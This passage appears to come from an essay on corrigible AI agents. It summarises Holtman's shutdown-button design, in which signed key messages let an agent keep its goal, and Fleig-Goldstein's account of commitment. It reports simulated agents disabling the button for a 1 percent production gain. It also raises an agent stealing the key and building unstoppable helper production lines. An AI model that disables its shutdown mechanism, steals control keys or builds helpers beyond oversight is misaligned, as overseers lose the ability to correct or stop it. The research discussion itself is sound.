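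Holtman warns that a high penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its goal from very unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites. An agent that cares this much about keeping a commitment is also vulnerable to threats from anyone who might be able to break it. Suppose someone says they will alter the agent's goal unless it hands over two cars. The cars are worth 4 points, so the agent should hand them over if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 2,500 chance that the person will carry out the threat.

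To implement the button, Holtman suggests that people regularly send the agent a message, signed with a secret key, that permits it to keep its present goal. If the messages stop, the agent acts as if someone had pressed the button. The agent therefore needs outside consent to keep its goal, and the default is sensible because the agent doesn't become free to do as it likes if the keyholders disappear. It could still steal the key, so people would have to make stealing it take more effort than it was worth. In the simulations, the agent disabled the button when doing so increased production by just 1 percent.

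A rule about what an agent may do to itself needs a matching rule about what it may build, because helpers that the agent builds can also escape the limit. Holtman's basic design gives the agent no reason either to build or to avoid building a second production line that nobody can stop. Adding a term to the agent's goal fixes this for a line that makes whole petrol cars, but not for a line that makes only their engines.

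Someone who accepts a promise from a corrigible agent also has to trust the people who can correct it, because they can fix its mistakes but can also make it break promises they find inconvenient. In the promise game, the partner should trust an otherwise reliable agent only if the chance that these people will make it break its promise is below one half.

### Whether a commitment has to be open to revision

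Some philosophers would object that a locked agent isn't really committed to anything, since only the lock keeps it on course. Fleig-Goldstein cites Christine Korsgaard's idea of self-government, in which an agent asks whether its grounds for acting are good reasons and regulates itself accordingly. He also cites Akeel Bilgrami, who thinks a committed person must be ready to criticize themselves when they fall short and to try to do better.

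Fleig-Goldstein makes this testable. He argues that an agent is committed to a goal if and only if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal, meaning that when its limitations change, it changes its approach to keep doing as well as it can. For example, GPT-3 would accept a user's claim that 3 + 3 = 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 has a real, though limited, commitment to getting things right.

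His argument still allows some locks. It requires an agent to be able to revise its methods, but not its commitments, so designers can lock what the agent cares about if they leave its methods open to change. Suppose an agent has promised to deliver goods and plans to send them by truck, but the road floods. If it can't revise its plan, it will fail. An agent with a fixed commitment and flexible methods will look for a train.

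Korsgaard's idea seems to require more, because a self-governing agent can also ask whether a commitment was a good one. But an agent could be free to question its promise and argue for release without having the power to drop the commitment immediately. Any change to its motives might have to wait, or need its partner's consent. This would give it a chance to discover real mistakes without letting it act on every convenient argument.

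Fleig-Goldstein's account also suggests which edits to allow. He compares two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving. One thinks this would be wrong but would be too weak to resist, and the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. Training in self-control might stop the first from eating meat, but not the second. An agent that breaks promises only when it is desperate resembles the first vegan. Letting it calm itself would help it keep the commitments it already has, so a ban on all edits would make it less reliable.

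He calls one commitment stronger than another if it fails only in situations where the other also fails, but not in all of them. By this standard, an agent that keeps its promises even when it could edit away its guilt is more strongly committed than an otherwise identical one that keeps them only when it can't. A lock hides this difference, because both agents behave well while it is in place. To tell them apart, someone would have to remove the lock when little was at stake and see what each agent did. A partner who only wants the goods delivered doesn't need to know which kind of agent it is dealing with, as long as the lock holds.
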